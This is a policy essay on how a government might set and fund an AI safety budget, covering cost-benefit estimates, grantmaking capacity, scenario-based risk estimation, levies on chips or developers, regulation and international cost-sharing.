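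Nobody has observed this reduction, and the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Most thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They may still be right about DNA screening, but their error suggests that a ministry shouldn't assume a safeguard will work for a decade just because it would work against today's models.

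The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that many experts on AI and biology were similarly confident that governments and companies could already reduce the risk meaningfully. They favoured several layers of defence, so that preparedness limits the damage if prevention fails. But poor data makes it hard to establish how large the risk is now, and without that baseline a ministry can't tell whether halving the risk removes 0.02 points or 0.002.

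Evidence about loss of control is weaker still, and Gan's estimates of what extra safety research achieves are only illustrative.

### How fast can researchers use the money?

Spending £5 billion on research over a decade means spending £500 million a year, and there may not be enough good projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its grants for research on making AI do what people intend drew over 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The fund holds £27 million, so the average grant can't be more than £450,000. Funding all 101 proposals at that rate would have cost about £45 million, less than a tenth of the £500 million. A larger fund might attract larger proposals.

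Charities are already spending more than this. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of its staff says the main constraint is a shortage of people who can find and assess projects. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million. At those rates, a ministry would need 10 to 33 grantmakers to spend $1 billion a year, and only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide.

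Some readers doubted the post, which was a job advertisement. One named five established organisations that could use another $10 million. Another estimated that the field had only about 28 workers for each grantmaker, which didn't sound like a heavy load. The funder replied that finding a founder and setting up a new organisation takes much longer than renewing a grant. Both sides may be right, since existing groups could probably use tens of millions more but not £500 million a year.

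*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026. Few senior researchers are available to supervise them, so a ministry could easily hire many beginners and still get little good research.

Each pound also buys less if spending grows faster than the supply of researchers. Suppose the ministry doubles research spending in a year while the number of qualified researchers grows by only a fifth. Spending per researcher then rises by two-thirds, and the £5 billion might remove 0.012 points of risk instead of 0.02. That reduction is still worth £16.8 billion, more than the £5 billion spent, so spending quickly is better than not spending at all. A slower programme would be better only if the danger were far enough in the future.

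### Budgeting when experts disagree

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. The method builds on a US terrorism insurance scheme in which officials send insurers a detailed scenario and ask how much the described attack would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

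For AI, the process would work like this:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate the scenario's probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The agency combines their estimates, taking real events into account, and publishes the result.
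4. It writes another scenario and repeats the process.

A ministry could use the answers to value a safeguard. Suppose underwriters estimate a 1 in 500 chance of the subway attack each year and expect it to kill 1,000 people, but think the chance would fall to 1 in 1,000 if AI models reliably refused to help. The safeguard then prevents one expected death a year in this scenario, worth £2 million. The ministry would add up the results from many scenarios, without double-counting where scenarios overlap.

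This should work best for disasters of moderate size. Under the American scheme, insurers mainly estimate losses, which they know how to do. For extinction, the loss is obvious and only the probability is hard to estimate, and underwriters have no more experience with that than anyone else. Detail can also mislead, because people often find a detailed story more believable even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to reduce excessive pessimism by exposing implausible steps, but this is worth testing.

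A ministry can sometimes act before its experts agree. Suppose half of them think each measure in the worked case removes 0.02 points and the other half think 0.002. Even without counting future generations, testing is worth funding on both views, so £1 billion is a reasonable minimum budget. If the two views are equally likely to be right, research is worth (£28 billion + £2.8 billion) ÷ 2 = £15.4 billion on average, and the ministry should fund it too.

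Other minimum budgets don't use probabilities. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to safety. These rules are simple, but they tie safety spending to the size of the industry, whether or not the extra money would reduce the risk.

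Some measures pay for themselves by preventing familiar disasters. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, cutting its yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures cost less than that, so a minister who thinks engineered extinction is impossible could still support them. Similarly, a ministry could favour AI safety measures that also prevent fraud or cyberattacks.

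### Paying to find out

A trial can be very valuable if it stops the ministry from making an expensive mistake. With future generations counted, which doubles the value of each reduction, the data centres are worth £56 billion if the optimistic experts are right and £5.6 billion if the pessimistic ones are, or £30.8 billion on average. They cost £30 billion, so the expected gain from building them is only £0.8 billion.

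Suppose a trial could show which experts are right before construction starts. The ministry would build the data centres only if the optimists were right, gaining £26 billion half the time, or £13 billion on average. The trial is therefore worth up to £13 billion − £0.8 billion = £12.2 billion. If the trial took one year of the decade, the data centres would lose about a tenth of their benefit, but the average gain would still be £10.2 billion.

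Real trials are less conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether access to AI models improved people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts too, so some may have followed the group.

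The ministry can also commit money in stages. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes such an arrangement for Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Resolution gets $108 million outright and another $52 million if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Pirate Wires (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after Resolution's founding, so a funder can find a recipient for a large sum quickly. Staging protects the funder if hiring fails, but not if a well-staffed team does useless research. A ministry should therefore also make later payments depend on results, such as whether a new control method survives outside experts' attempts to defeat it.

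### Who should pay?

If taxpayers pay, the £6 billion budget costs each of the 70 million residents about £86 over the decade, and the £36 billion budget costs about £514.

Governments could instead charge the industry that creates the risk. Jones asks whether they should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. If companies in the country bought £20 billion of these chips a year, a 3% tax would raise £600 million, enough for both testing and research.

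A levy on chips is easy to collect, but the rate is the same whether the chips run a hospital's diagnostic system or a dangerous model. It may also lead companies to put their data centres abroad. A levy on developers of the most capable models would be better targeted, although the few companies paying it would have more reason to lobby against it. Either way, the amount raised shouldn't determine the budget. If chip sales doubled, revenue would double, but the number of good projects to fund might not increase.

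So far, developers' voluntary contributions to outside research have been small. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the alignment fund's £27 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share just over $5 million.

A government could also require developers to devote more of their own computing power to safety. Gan asks whether that power should come from serving customers or from developing stronger AI. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking power from customers reduces the services they get now. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers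 wait longer for better AI.

Whether customers are better off giving up services or accepting slower capability research depends on the share of computing power they would receive once development ends and capability research no longer needs its share. If they would receive more than 63.5%, they lose more from delay than from giving up some services now. If they would receive less, capability research should contribute too. The 63.5% threshold rises as the sacrifice grows. Once customers would have to give up three times as much as in Gan's main case, taking the computing power from capability research is better for them at any share.

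Gan also notes that, according to one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its computing spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. If most of that is capability research, slowing it is the cheaper option for customers whatever happens later. A regulator would still struggle to enforce the rule, because developers could label capability research as safety research, and some projects are both.

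A measure has a cost whichever of these choices the government makes. If the measure forces a developer to give up £1 billion of services to customers, the ministry should enter £1 billion as the cost, even though the Treasury pays nothing.

### When a rule does more than a grant

The safeguards that the biology experts rated highly are mostly rules. A DNA seller that screens its customers has higher costs and may lose orders to one that doesn't. A legal requirement to screen would change that because every seller in the country would have to comply, but a government grant for better screening software would not.

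Suppose such a rule costs sellers £500 million over a decade and costs the government £20 million to enforce. If it removed 0.02 points of risk, the ministry would list it at the full £520 million, and it would rank above testing. Officials might regulate too much if they counted only the government's £20 million. The rule still belongs on the list, because a list of spending programmes alone would omit one of the best measures available.

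Rules also help when only developers can do the work. OpenAI says research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. A government could give universities more computing power, but it might get more safety for its money by requiring developers to do some of this research or to let outsiders use their models.

Grants are more useful than rules when nobody yet knows how to do what a rule would require. For example, Parliament can't usefully order developers to install a reliable method of controlling superhuman AI before someone has invented one. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety work also advances AI capabilities. If a project removes 0.02 points of risk through better control but adds 0.005 by speeding up development, the ministry should value only the net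 reduction of 0.015 points.

### Sharing the cost between countries

In the worked case, the data centres cost £30 billion and are worth £28 billion to the country, before any allowance for future generations. If they also protected a neighbour with the same population and the same value of life, each government could pay £15 billion and its country would get £28 billion of benefits. The measure would then be worth its cost, even though neither country values safety more than before.

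In a larger example from Shulman and Thornley, a $1 trillion measure lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, this is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the measure is too expensive for the United States alone. If other countries paid $400 billion, the American share would fall to $600 billion and the measure would pass a cost-benefit test.

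Testing and research don't need such an agreement, because the country gains enough from them to justify paying for them on its own. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states in this position. But if each country waits for the other to pay, even the £1 billion of testing could be delayed. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race to build advanced AI, which would undo some of the benefit.

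Small countries gain the most from sharing. In the scenario above, the safeguards against engineered epidemics would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year worldwide (0.85% of 100,000). At £2 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth £1.7 billion. A country with 70 million of the world's 8 billion people that considered only its own residents would count about seven of those deaths, for a benefit of roughly £15 million. It might therefore reject a rule whose worldwide benefits far exceed its cost.

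The alignment fund is a modest example of cost sharing. The British, Canadian and Australian institutes fund it with companies and charities, and new partners helped raise the total from £15 million to £27 million. Their contributions increase safety spending only to the extent that the partners wouldn't have spent the money on similar research anyway.

### Who should set the budget?

A finance ministry could adopt Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test as a standing rule. It already controls the money and can make sure a life saved from AI counts as much as one saved on the roads. But it has a reason to doubt any estimate that would require it to spend £5 billion.

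An independent committee could provide the estimates instead. Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008, recommends limits on emissions and reports on progress, and the government has to respond. A similar committee for AI could publish its estimate of how much risk each measure removes, and ministers who used a different figure would have to explain why. It would have a harder job than the climate committee, which can check its advice against measured emissions.

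A future generations commissioner, like the one in Wales, could argue for people not yet born and would be well placed to challenge a budget that ignored permanent disempowerment. But most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe in the next decade are already alive, so a budget that relied mainly on the commissioner would neglect the largest group of victims. The Welsh experience also suggests that a commissioner without money or legal powers may change few decisions.

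Each of these institutions could handle a different part of the calculation. In the worked case, the budget could range from £1 billion to £6 billion depending on the committee's view of effectiveness, and a commitment to future generations could raise the £6 billion to £36 billion. The committee should judge effectiveness, which is a technical question. Parliament should decide on the commitment after hearing from the commissioner, because citizens would be paying for something beyond their own safety. The finance ministry would then apply the rule.

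The committee would need protection from conflicts of interest, because many people who understand AI safety work for developers that would pay the levy or for research groups that would receive the grants. Carpenter and colleagues keep the people who write scenarios separate from those who estimate their probability, and a government could similarly bar committee members from judging measures that would pay their employers. The committee should also update its estimates at least once a year, and sooner if a new model passes a test that experts did not expect any model to pass until 2030.
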